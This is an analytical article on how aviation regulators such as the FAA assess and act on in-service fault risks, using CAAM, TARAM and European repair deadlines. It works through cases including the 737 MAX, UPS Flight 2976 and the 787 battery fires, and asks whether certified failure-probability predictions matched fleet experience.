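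Two smaller changes also matter. Under the 2003 circular, a condition was no longer considered unsafe while airlines were following an approved programme to correct it. The draft takes the more candid position that the condition remains unresolved but flying may be acceptable. In 2003 the FAA also promised separate limits for level 5 events once it had enough experience. According to the draft, the engine community has no plans to develop them, so analysts would keep using the level 4 limits.

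The draft was not final agency action, and a February 2026 copy of the FAA's website still listed the 2003 circular as active.

### The method for the rest of the aircraft

The FAA had no formal method for analysing the risk of faults outside the engines until 2011, when it introduced the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The FAA explains in the draft policy *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes* that its engineers had previously relied on judgement and, very loosely, on certification guidance. A revised TARAM handbook was open for comment in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from MARPA, a trade association for makers of replacement parts.

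TARAM measures fleet risk in weighted events. An accident that kills everyone exposed to it counts as one, and an accident that kills half of them counts as 0.5. For a fault with a constant failure rate, the formula is:

fleet risk = F × U × T × N × CP × FIR

- F is how often the fault occurs per flight hour.
- U is the hours each aircraft flies per day.
- T is the number of days the fleet will keep flying with the fault.
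- N is the average number of aircraft.
- CP is the conditional probability that the fault leads to a particular unsafe outcome, such as a crash.
- FIR is the fatal injury ratio, the chance that a person exposed to that outcome dies.

Multiplying the result by the number of people exposed gives the expected deaths. The threshold for a safety issue is 0.02 weighted events over the fleet's remaining life, or three expected deaths if an accident would expose 150 people or more. The two limits are equal at 150 people. A separate threshold for individual risk, 10⁻⁷ deaths per person per flight hour, protects people on a small fleet whose total risk may look low.

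In the handbook's example, nine capacitors in an entertainment system have short-circuited in 8.64 million flight hours. One burned through the container that was meant to stop a fire from spreading. Engineers assume that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrolled fire and that 90% of such fires would cause a crash:

- Short circuits: 9 ÷ 8.64 million ≈ 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour
- Future flying: 335 aircraft × 2.1 hours × 12,053 days ≈ 8.5 million hours
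- Conditional probability of a crash: 1/9 × 1/20 × 0.9 = 0.005
- Fleet risk: 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ × 8.5 million × 0.005 × 0.68 ≈ 0.03

The individual risk is 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, well within its threshold. But the fleet risk exceeds 0.02, so the engineer recommends a directive.

The decision depends on an assumed one-in-20 chance of a fire, because no fire has ever occurred. At one in 40, the fleet risk would have been about 0.015, below the threshold. The worksheet for the same example gives the chance of a fire as one in four, which would raise the fleet risk to about 0.15. The short-circuit rate comes from nine events and is reasonably well known, so more data on capacitors would not remove most of the uncertainty.

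Parts that wear out also need a different approach. Engineers fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that lets the failure rate change with age, and apply it to the age of each aircraft. For structural cracks, the FAA warns against the occasional mistake of counting only the rare flights with extreme loads. An undetected crack keeps growing until an ordinary flight can break the part.

Unlike CAAM, which adds a severe event when data are sparse, TARAM calls for best estimates and discourages deliberately cautious ones. The FAA reasons that exaggerated risk estimates could divert its limited resources from more dangerous faults. This concern is fair, but avoiding deliberate caution makes the treatment of uncertainty more important. The draft recommends varying the main assumptions when they are very uncertain, when the outcome would be severe, or when the result exceeds two-thirds of a threshold.

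The FAA does not use TARAM to judge whether the original certification was correct, and the draft tells engineers not to. Whether certified systems met their predictions is therefore a separate question, although much of the same data is relevant to it.

### Europe's limit on the time to fix a fault

European guidance links the seriousness of a risk directly to the time available for fixing it. The higher the estimated rate of catastrophic accidents from a fault, the less an affected aircraft may fly before its repair:

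| Catastrophic accidents per flight hour | Average flying before the fix | Approximate calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,000 hours | 12 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 hours | 6 months |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 hours | 6 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | 150 hours | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | 15 hours | Return to base |

The numbers in each row multiply to the same result, a 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ chance of catastrophe per aircraft. An aircraft that flew 60,000 hours at the overall target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour would have a lifetime risk of 6 × 10⁻³. One fault adds a fortieth of that risk, so ten such faults would add a quarter.

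The rule is easy to apply and shows how much risk delay adds. But the table sets an allowance for each aircraft, not for the fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each used the full allowance, the expected number of accidents would be 0.15, more than the 0.1 allowed for level 4 events under the American engine guidelines. The deadline also depends on the estimated accident rate, which may be very uncertain just after a first accident.

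### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA faced that problem in October 2018, when a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a flight control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled.

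During certification, Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement, pull back on the controls, correct the trim and, if necessary, switch off the electric motor that moved the tail. This allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled this out.

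The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined these assumptions in 2019 and found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an MCAS activation in a simulator, but without the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. On the real flights, crews also faced a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings, and MCAS activated again after pilots corrected it. In 2020 a House of Representatives committee reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic.

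The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days after the Lion Air crash. It gave airlines three days to add instructions to their flight manuals for recognising the problem and switching off the electric trim. The directive did not name MCAS.

In December 2018 the FAA used TARAM to estimate the risk if Boeing did not change MCAS. It forecast about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which would eventually number some 4,800 aircraft. If each crash killed everyone on board, this would be 750 times the threshold of 0.02 weighted events in the current draft handbook. The FAA therefore knew the design needed correcting. It let the aircraft keep flying and relied on the new instructions to control the risk while Boeing rewrote the software.

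On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people. The crew had switched off the electric trim, as the directive instructed, but could not move the tail by hand at high speed and apparently switched it back on. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after most other regulators had. It let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 with software that compared two sensors and limited what MCAS could do.

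A rough calculation shows why waiting could have looked acceptable. If the 15 forecast crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each, there would be about one every 10,000 aircraft-years. Boeing's deliveries suggest that the fleet flew for about 115 aircraft-years between the two crashes, so the forecast implied only about a 1% chance of a second crash in that period.

The service record pointed to a much higher risk. The fleet had flown about 150 aircraft-years by the time of the first crash. That rate implies about 0.8 more crashes over the next 115 aircraft-years, or a slightly better than even chance of at least one. A rate estimated from a single crash is unreliable, and the FAA had reason to hope that its instructions would help. But it needed strong evidence that they would to justify a forecast so far below the observed rate.

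The European table shows how much the choice between the long-run forecast and the observed rate mattered. At 3,000 flight hours per aircraft per year, the forecast is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour, which would allow about 17 months for a fix. The observed rate is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour, which would allow about eight days.

Much of the difference comes from the assumption about pilots. According to Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, the FAA's analysis assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. At the time, there had been two known unintended activations, both on the same Lion Air aircraft. The first crew recovered with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, and the aircraft crashed the next day with a different crew. CAAM does not cover flight controls, but because one of the two activations ended in a crash, its rule would have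 given a hazard ratio of one in two instead of one in 100. Two events are too few to establish the true rate, but they make it hard to justify assuming that 99% of crews would respond correctly.

### The National Academies' review

Congress ordered an independent review of TARAM after the MAX crashes. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that neither the handbook nor the FAA's wider procedure explained how to account for uncertainty in safety decisions. An engineer could therefore give managers a single number for fleet risk without showing how far off it might be. The committee wanted results to include measures such as confidence intervals.

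It also recommended better data and more systematic models of how failures lead to accidents, including the part played by people and software. These recommendations address the main weakness of the MAX estimate. The result depended at least as much on how pilots would respond to several alarms at once as on the sensor failure rate, and counts of failed parts don't measure pilots' responses.

The National Academies also found the status of the guidance unclear, because a regional FAA office had issued it even though it covered all large airliners, and other policies had changed since. The committee described TARAM as an initial attempt at a systematic method and asked the FAA to update its policy within 18 months.

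The revised draft came out in March 2025, after that deadline, and responds to some of the criticism. It requires engineers to record where each input came from and how confident they are in it, and it lists human reliability as a typical input to vary. If the FAA had raised the assumed share of MAX crews that failed to respond from one in 100 to one in ten, its forecast would have risen from 15 crashes to 150.

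The draft does not go as far as the committee wanted. It recommends the sensitivity check but does not require it, and the thresholds apply to a single best estimate. It advises engineers to vary only one or two inputs at a time, because setting every input to its worst value would give an unrealistic estimate. This advice is reasonable, but managers still have to decide what to do when the low estimate is within the threshold and the high one is far above it.

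### UPS Flight 2976

The crash of a UPS cargo aircraft in November 2025 raises a different problem, whether anyone recognises early failures as a danger at all. The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-11, was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, when its left engine and the pylon that held it broke away from the wing. The crash killed the three crew members and 12 people on the ground.

In its preliminary report, the NTSB described fatigue cracks in the lugs that attached the back of the pylon to the wing. The aircraft had made about 21,000 flights, and the special inspection of these lugs was not due until 29,200. The FAA grounded the MD-11 within days, before anyone had established how many other aircraft had cracks.

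The NTSB reported in January 2026 that a bearing between the lugs had also cracked around its outer ring. It said that Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, had sent airlines a service letter in 2011 about four earlier failures of the same ring on three other aircraft. Boeing judged that such a failure would not endanger a flight. The letter recommended a visual inspection every five years, but airlines do not legally have to follow service letters.

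CAAM covers engine pylons, so its cautious rules offer a way to test that judgement. None of the four failures had led to an engine separation, so an analyst could assume that the next would and use a ratio of one in five. Of the five separations of high-bypass engines that the FAA counted between 1982 and 2000, three reached level 4 or worse:

- Separation after a ring failure: 1/5 = 0.2
- Level 4 outcome after a separation: 3/5 = 0.6
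- Level 4 outcome after a ring failure: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

On these assumptions, one more ring failure would exceed the short-term limit of 0.1. The FAA warns that assuming the worst about the next event can be overly cautious, and Boeing's engineers may have had good structural reasons for a much lower figure. The NTSB had also not yet determined what caused the accident, including whether the ring failed before the lugs. But four failures without a separation were too few to show that the danger was negligible, because by the rule behind the 95% upper confidence bound, they were compatible with a separation in up to about half of all ring failures.

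The revised hazard ratios could make a future case look less serious. The FAA's draft lists six separations of high-bypass engines up to 2012 and lowers the level 5 ratio from 0.40 to 0.17. The additional harmless separation explains only part of this drop. The rest comes from one event that was level 5 in the 2003 circular and is level 4 in the draft, probably because the FAA took it from an older report that had no level 5 category.

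## Did certified systems meet their predicted failure probabilities?

In the ten years to 2025, airliner system and engine failures caused fatal accidents at less than a tenth of the regulators' overall limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Predictions for individual parts and failure conditions are harder to judge because manufacturers publish few of them. Several of those that became public were badly wrong, but most became public only because something had failed.

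### All system failures together

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 31 fatal accidents involving large commercial jets between 2016 and 2025. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of officials and industry leaders, assigns each accident one main category. It attributed three of the 31 to failures of the aircraft's systems or components and two to engine failures.

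Boeing gives flight hours as a running total since 1959, which had reached 1,969 million by the end of 2025. The total at the end of 2015, from Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2016), was 1,321 million. The rate is therefore:

- Flying in the decade: 1,969 million − 1,321 million = 648 million flight hours
- System and engine failures: 5 ÷ 648 million ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour

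This is about a thirteenth of the 10⁻⁷ limit, which would have meant about 65 such accidents. With five events, the 95% upper confidence bound is 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, still a sixth of the limit. The flight hours are approximate because Boeing revises its data between editions, but the differences are too small to matter here. For example, subtracting the total in Boeing's *2024 Statistical Summary* from the latest one gives 80 million hours for 2025, while Boeing's direct figure is 78.3 million.

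How accidents are classified could make more difference. In both the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the same flight control function, but Boeing seems to have put them in different categories. Its table for eastern and southern Africa has one fatal accident, the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and counts it as a system failure. Its table for Asia and the Pacific has no system failures, so the Lion Air crash must be in another category, apparently loss of control.

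Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) and Boeing's accident statistics both leave out the Air India 787 crash because investigators have not yet established its cause. Such omissions may be temporary. Boeing left out the 2016 EgyptAir crash until a classification group moved it from "unknown" to "fire", and first included it in its 2026 edition.

The table shows how much the answer changes with more pessimistic choices.

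| Fatal accidents counted, 2016–2025 | Number | Rate per flight hour | Share of the 10⁻⁷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and engine failures, as classified | 5 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8% |
| Also Lion Air and Air India | 7 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 11% |
| Also every other loss of control | 12 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 19% |
| All fatal accidents, including Air India | 32 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 49% |

Even if system failures had caused every fatal accident of the decade, the fleet would have been within the limit. Boeing also lists 81 hull losses, meaning aircraft destroyed, or damaged and not repaired. That is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour from all causes, which is above the limit. System failures would have to account for 65 of these losses to reach the limit, which is unlikely. Hull losses are also a poor measure of danger because, as Airbus points out, damage that is worth repairing on a new aircraft can be enough to write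 off an old one.

The five accidents also differ in severity and cause. Only two destroyed the aircraft, the Ethiopian crash and apparently the UPS crash at Louisville. The two engine failures killed one person each, and the remaining accident killed one person outside the aircraft. Airbus's category includes manufacturing and maintenance faults, which a manufacturer's fault tree may not cover. The UPS aircraft lost an engine after the engine's mounting cracked, and the rule containing the probability limits does not cover the airframe's structure. A count of only the failures the rule covers would probably be lower.

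The overall rate is good evidence that the system of design, certification, maintenance and correction works, but weaker evidence that the predictions were accurate. The limit assumes a hundred catastrophic failure conditions at 10⁻⁹ each, but eight such conditions would be enough to produce the observed rate. This could be because most conditions are far less likely than their limits allow, or because crews often recover from failures that analysts expected to be fatal.

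Every aspect of flying has also become safer, and systems have not obviously improved more than the others. Regulators originally assumed that system failures caused a tenth of serious accidents. System failures caused five of the 31 fatal accidents, or 16%, but with so few events the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 34%.

The worldwide accident rate can be low even when one aircraft type has a poor record. Boeing puts the 737 MAX's rate at 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures, about four times that of the previous generation of 737. That rate comes from two crashes caused by the same failure condition, and they barely affect the worldwide total. If MAX flights average two and a half hours, the rate for that one condition is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which is slightly above the allowance for all system failures on the type and about a hundred times the limit for a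 single catastrophic condition.

### Component predictions

Any fault tree depends on the failure rates of its components. Steven Bond, an engineer who had built a failure database at the equipment maker TRW Lucas Aerospace, examined the sources of those rates in his doctoral thesis, *Aircraft System Safety* (2006). He argues that the data were often poor and that manufacturers seldom went back to check them.

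His most direct comparison is from a 1987 US Army survey. Nine manufacturers had supplied radios of a common design and predicted the mean time between failures with the same military handbook, MIL-HDBK-217. The survey compared these predictions with the radios' performance in use.

| Manufacturer | Predicted hours between failures | Observed hours | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,247 | 1,160 | 6.2 |
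| 2 | 5,765 | 74 | 78 |
| 3 | 3,500 | 624 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 2,174 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 51 | 49 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 1,056 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 1,600 | 3,612 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1,400 | 98 | 14 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 472 | 2.1 |

The Army required 1,250 hours between failures. Eight manufacturers predicted that their radios would meet this, and two did. The typical radio failed between five and six times as often as predicted. The predictions also did not help in choosing between manufacturers, since the rank correlation between predicted and observed reliability was almost zero. The most reliable radio came from the company with the third-lowest prediction.

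An error of this size would be serious in an airliner because it compounds across redundant systems. If two independent backups each failed 5.6 times as often as predicted, they would fail together about 31 times as often as predicted. But soldiers handle radios roughly, and Bond accepts that mishandling probably affected the results. A spokesman for the laboratory that maintained the handbook said the handbook was not intended to predict reliability in the field. The laboratory last updated it in 1995, though engineers were still using it when Bond wrote.

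Regulators prefer failure rates from the service history of similar parts, which should be better. They can still mislead if the conditions change. Bond describes a four-engined military patrol aircraft whose generators each had a predicted failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Crews often shut down two engines to save fuel, leaving two generators to power everything. The prediction had assumed a moderate load. When challenged, the manufacturer acknowledged that near maximum output each generator would fail about ten times as often. In Bond's simplified calculation, which ignores the length of the flight, this changes the result as follows:

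- Both generators at moderate load: (10⁻⁵)² = 10⁻¹⁰
- Both generators near maximum load: (10⁻⁴)² = 10⁻⁸

The first result meets the 10⁻⁹ limit for catastrophic failures, and the second is ten times that limit. The design was too far advanced to change much by the time anyone did this calculation.

In another of his cases, a manufacturer guaranteed that a generator for a large passenger aircraft would run 15,000 hours between failures. The generator seemed very reliable at first, but after about two years its reliability fell well below the guarantee. Some kinds of failure were much more frequent than predicted, and engineers had not expected others to disable the generator. A check in the first year would have supported the prediction, which is a good reason to repeat such checks as equipment ages.

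These cases show that large errors occurred, but not how common they were. Bond chose them to illustrate problems, and his wider review of 112 accidents and incidents between 2001 and 2005 began with events in which equipment had evidently failed. Estimating how often predictions are wrong requires a sample of components chosen before their service records were known. Few such comparisons have been published for airliner parts.

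### Engine fragments

Engines have generally stayed close to their shutdown targets in service. A separate target covers uncontained failures, in which parts break out through the casing. American engine rules treat the escape of high-energy fragments as a hazardous engine effect. A manufacturer must predict that such effects will be extremely remote, meaning a rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per engine-hour.

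The heaviest rotating parts, such as discs, may have no numerical prediction to check. Regulators accept that nobody can sensibly estimate the probability that a disc will break, so manufacturers can instead rely on strict requirements for its material, manufacture and inspection, and retire it after a fixed number of flights.

The available counts allow only a rough comparison for the rest. Boeing does not count damage limited to an engine as substantial damage, so its accident totals can omit an uncontained failure that injures nobody and does not damage the airframe. The FAA's figures for 1982 to 2000, from its method for assessing engine faults, include 103 events in which fan blade fragments escaped and 12 involving compressor discs.

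Fleet hours set a minimum for the rate. The jets in Boeing's statistics flew 1,321 million hours between 1959 and 2015. Even if every one of them had four engines, they accumulated no more than 5.3 billion engine-hours:

- Fan blades and compressor discs: 115 ÷ 5.3 billion ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸ per engine-hour
- Compressor discs alone: 12 ÷ 5.3 billion ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹ per engine-hour

The true rates must have been several times higher, because the events occurred in only 19 of those 57 years and most jets have two or three engines. The combined rate was probably near the top of the permitted range and may have exceeded it. But many blade fragments have too little energy to count as hazardous, so these figures do not show that engines missed the target.

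Large parts still occasionally escape from engines. A turbine disc burst on an American Airlines 767 at Chicago in 2016, and a fan hub broke up on an Air France A380 over Greenland in 2017. Counting two engines per aircraft, the fleet ran for about 1.3 billion engine-hours in the decade to 2025, so these two events alone give a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per engine-hour. Nobody died in either, so neither is among the five fatal accidents that Boeing attributes to system and engine failures.

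### The Boeing 787 battery

The clearest published failure of a numerical prediction involved the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. Each aircraft had two batteries of the same eight-cell model. One was the main battery, and the other was for the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity on the ground. An overheated cell could vent, releasing hot gas and flammable liquid.

According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing calculated during certification that a 787 battery cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries failed when the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. On 7 January 2013, the auxiliary power unit battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan.

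If the prediction had been right, the probability of at least two such events follows from the Poisson distribution:

- Expected events: 52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052
- Probability of two or more: 1 − e^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 1.35 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 74,000

If Boeing's figure applied to each of the two batteries separately, the expected number would double and the probability would be about 1 in 19,000. Picking out the worst-looking of many predictions would not explain the result either. If the 787's designers had made a thousand predictions like this one, all of them correct, the chance that any would look this wrong over the same period would be only a little over 1%.

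The calculation assumes the two events were independent, but they may have had a common cause. A good prediction should have included any common cause that could disable batteries within days of each other. Two events in 52,000 hours is one per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. This estimate is imprecise, but even the lowest rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is 68 times the predicted rate.

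The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) traced the number to failure records for similar lithium-ion batteries and concluded that deriving it this way was "probably inappropriate". Failure records for other batteries are relevant only if the new ones are designed, manufactured and used in much the same way.

The tests had a similar weakness. During development, engineers drove a nail into a cell to create an internal short circuit, and the overheating did not spread through the battery. When investigators repeated the test with the battery grounded by a wire, as it was on the aircraft, the overheating spread. The Japan Transport Safety Board considers that Boeing should not have used the original result to exclude internal short circuits from the safety assessment.

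In the United States, the NTSB also found that the tested battery differed from the final design, and that the manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had not tested it under the most severe conditions possible in service. Boeing had not considered that a short circuit in one cell could make all the others overheat. At the factory, investigators saw welding produce stray debris. Debris or wrinkles inside the cells could cause a short circuit, and inspections could not reliably detect either. Investigators in both countries thought short circuits had probably started the failures, but the Japanese board could not identify how the short circuit in its case had formed.

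The FAA grounded American 787s until airlines had installed a modified battery in a steel enclosure, with a duct to carry smoke outside. In January 2014 another main battery overheated, at Tokyo's Narita airport. The Japan Transport Safety Board counted this as the third event in under 250,000 flight hours. At the predicted rate, the chance of three or more events in that time would have been about 1 in 390,000. The enclosure was a sensible response to uncertainty about the failure rate, because it limits the harm from a failing cell however often cells fail.

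No one died in these incidents. They contradicted a prediction lower in the fault tree but did not directly test the 10⁻⁹ limit for catastrophic failures. Because failures at that lower level were frequent enough to count, the error could be discovered about fifteen months after the 787 entered airline service, before a battery fire destroyed an aircraft.

### The 737 rudder and the Qantas A330

Rarer failures can take much longer to discover, as happened with the Boeing 737's rudder. In 1994 a USAir 737 rolled out of control near Pittsburgh and crashed, killing all 132 people on board. Investigators concluded that a valve controlling the rudder had probably jammed, and that the rudder had moved opposite to the pilots' command. They then revised their report on a similar crash at Colorado Springs in 1991.

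The valve had two sliding parts, so that one could still work if the other jammed. Investigators found that even valves built within the permitted tolerances could allow the reversal. Bond says that FAA officials worried about hidden valve failures when they first certified the 737, but approved the design without changes. That certification was in 1967, before the FAA used today's numerical limits, so there was no 10⁻⁹ prediction to check.

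Boeing's figures for hull losses and accident rates imply that the two generations of 737 involved made about 136 million flights. If those flights lasted between one and two hours on average, the two crashes amount to between 7 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, roughly 7 to 15 times the modern limit. This rate understates the original risk because it includes many years of flying after Boeing had redesigned the valve.

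A failure condition exactly at the limit would have a 1% to 3% chance of occurring at least twice in that much flying. On an aircraft with a hundred such conditions, it would not be surprising if one had a record this bad by chance. The two crashes on their own were therefore weak evidence. The engineering investigation found that a valve could reverse the rudder, which was much stronger evidence and justified a redesign without waiting for more crashes.

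Less serious events might have provided a warning. Bond cites Boeing data on 187 reports of unexpected yawing or rolling by 737s between 1990 and 1994. The DC-9 and MD-80 family had three such reports in about 75 million flight hours. A difference this large deserved an explanation, even though airlines may have reported the events differently and many of the 737 events probably had nothing to do with the valve.

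By contrast, the failure behind a 2008 accident on a Qantas A330 may have been within its permitted rate. On a flight from Singapore to Perth, the aircraft pitched sharply nose down, injuring more than a hundred people. Aviation Week's *Aircraft Reliability*, a pilot's column, attributes this to a design flaw that, in very rare circumstances, let false readings of the aircraft's angle to the airflow trigger a nose-down command. Airbus has since corrected the flaw.

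Australian investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours by A330s and the closely related A340s. One event in 28 million hours is a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, about a third of the limit for a hazardous failure condition and 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one. Whether the system met its target therefore depends on how the failure is classified. Nobody died, so "hazardous" fits what happened, but the same command close to the ground could have been catastrophic. A single event is also consistent with a wide range of true rates. Airbus had good reason to correct the software either way.

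### Returning to the original assumptions

The 737 rudder was one of four cases in the NTSB's *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006). The others were the fuel tank explosion on TWA 800 in 1996, the Alaska Airlines crash of 2000 and the American Airlines crash in New York in 2001. The accidents in these four cases killed 715 people, about 60% of all deaths on US airlines from 1994 to 2001, excluding the 11 September attacks.

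The NTSB considered the certification process sound and said it had contributed to a very good safety record. But it found that the FAA's procedures did not ensure that anyone continued to check the assumptions made during certification against experience in service. It also found that the FAA did not adequately preserve the results of safety assessments. Without those records, engineers investigating a later failure might not know what the designers had assumed.

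Some of the missing assumptions had never been part of the numerical assessment. On the Alaska aircraft, an MD-83, a large screw turning in a nut adjusted the angle of the horizontal tail. The nut's threads wore away because mechanics had not greased the assembly properly, and the pilots lost control. Bond notes that this was the first catastrophic failure of its kind on the DC-9 family, although there was no backup if the threads failed. By the mid-1990s the family had flown at least 75 million hours without one, which by the rule of three is compatible with a failure rate of up to 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, forty times the catastrophic limit.

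For TWA 800, the doubtful assumption was that designers could prevent fuel tank explosions by keeping out every source of ignition. Bond lists three airliners destroyed by exploding fuel tanks between 1990 and 2001. In the New York crash, the tail fin broke off an Airbus A300 after the pilot repeatedly moved the rudder from side to side. The NTSB criticised safety assessments for excluding some structural failures and human responses. These accidents illustrate how a calculated probability can be correct for the failures in the fault tree while the aircraft remains vulnerable to others.

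The FAA had received similar advice four years earlier, when a study team led by its own staff reviewed how the agency certified airliners. Bond reports that the team found no reliable process to ensure that the assumptions in safety assessments matched the way airlines operated and maintained their aircraft. He complained that the team made no concrete proposals, and said that the typical safety assessment went unused once an aircraft entered service.

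The NTSB recommended a programme to keep assessing the risks of critical systems throughout an aircraft's life, but the FAA's later changes only partly provide one. The FAA's TARAM method deals with faults that have already appeared, not with whether the original certification was right.

New technology was also a problem, as with the 787 battery. The NTSB found that manufacturers lacked sufficient guidance on choosing and justifying the key assumptions in their assessments. During its investigation, it sent the FAA five recommendations on testing lithium-ion batteries and certifying new technology. The 737 MAX crashes later exposed another untested assumption, about how quickly pilots would respond to several warnings at once.

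A 2024 FAA rule requires the companies that design and build airliners to have safety management systems by May 2027, and to monitor whether their risk controls are working. This could link their safety assessments more closely to service experience, and should make it harder to ignore evidence against an assumption. But the rule does not specifically require a company to compare each predicted probability with the fleet's record, or to publish the result.

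### Why the public record is skewed

Almost every prediction described here became public because investigators were looking into a failure. When a valve fails as often as its designers expected, the failures go into routine maintenance records that few outsiders see. Counting famous errors therefore exaggerates how often predictions are wrong. An aircraft may have thousands of component predictions, so even a process that was right 99% of the time would leave many errors for investigators to find.

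Some prediction errors also go unnoticed. A crew may recover from a failure that analysts thought almost impossible, or mechanics may replace a part without asking why it keeps failing. The rarest failures may never occur, even if they are much more likely than predicted. The published cases therefore cannot show, even roughly, what percentage of predictions were correct.

Manufacturers could produce a much better estimate, at least for the less severe failures. The 787s with GE engines fly about 3.6 million hours a year. A major failure condition at its limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour would occur about 36 times a year in that fleet, enough to detect a twofold error within a year. A hazardous condition at 10⁻⁷ would occur only about once in three years, but a hundred such conditions together would produce about 36 events a year. The pooled count would show whether the predictions were too optimistic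 overall, but not which ones were wrong.

For a fair test, someone would have to choose the failure conditions before seeing the service data, and use the manufacturer's predictions instead of the regulatory limits. A condition predicted to occur at a tenth of its limit could occur five times as often as predicted and still comply. Manufacturers have the safety assessments that contain these predictions, and both they and the regulators receive the failure reports. Most of the assessments are confidential, so outsiders can check whether airliners are safe enough overall but can seldom check whether the predictions were right.

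## Why trust targets that no fleet can confirm?

Airliners have proved far safer than anyone could have shown by testing them. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, illustrated this with flight software. Realistic tests can show at best that a program fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours. Suppose every airliner had a hundred critical systems that each failed catastrophically once in 10,000 hours. At 50 million flight hours a year, the world's airlines would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. There were actually about 40 accidents a year at the time, from all causes.

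Researchers disagree about what explains the difference. John Downer, who studies technology and regulation at the University of Bristol, attributes it to long experience with designs that change slowly. Many engineers give more weight to redundancy and the analysis behind it. Bishop adds that once a software fault has caused a failure, airlines can remove it from every aircraft.

### Downer's argument

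In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) asks how regulators can be right about the reliability of new aircraft using a method that should not work. Officially, they test components and multiply the failure probabilities of those that back each other up.

Both steps depend on how closely the test or model resembles real flying. To test an engine against bird strikes, for example, engineers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still argue about the right species, number and speed. Multiplying the two engines' failure probabilities is also doubtful, because birds fly in flocks and may hit both engines.

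Small errors of this kind matter for a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, though they seldom do in ordinary engineering. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the tests missed a flaw that causes a failure every 100,000 hours, that possibility alone adds 10⁻⁸ per hour to the expected failure rate, which is ten times the target.

Downer argues that regulators really rely on how earlier aircraft performed, not on the tests and models. Once satisfied that the changes in a new aircraft will do no harm, they assume it will be about as reliable as the earlier ones. He calls this "actuarial more than it is predictive".

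Trusting these targets works because manufacturers are slow to change their designs. Electronic flight controls and composite materials were expected to save a lot of fuel, but airliner manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades. Large fleets of similar aircraft then fly long enough to expose rare failures, which investigators examine thoroughly. When two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s, investigators found that stress had concentrated at the corners of the windows, which pressure tests had not revealed. Such specific findings are useful for later aircraft only if their designs are very similar.

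A manufacturer with a fundamentally different design would therefore have to start almost from the beginning. Downer's example is Concorde, which had a new wing shape, new alloys and an unusually high cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years. One crashed, in 2000, giving a rate of 20 crashes per million flights. The rate for the Boeing 737 MAX, which has a poor record for a modern airliner, is 0.27.

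A rate based on one crash is very uncertain. An aircraft that crashed on average once in a million flights would still have a 5% chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights. Even that rate is nearly four times the MAX's, although jets of Concorde's generation would be a fairer comparison. The 10⁻⁹ target came from work on Concorde, which was the first aircraft it applied to and is also Downer's main example of regulators misjudging a design's safety.

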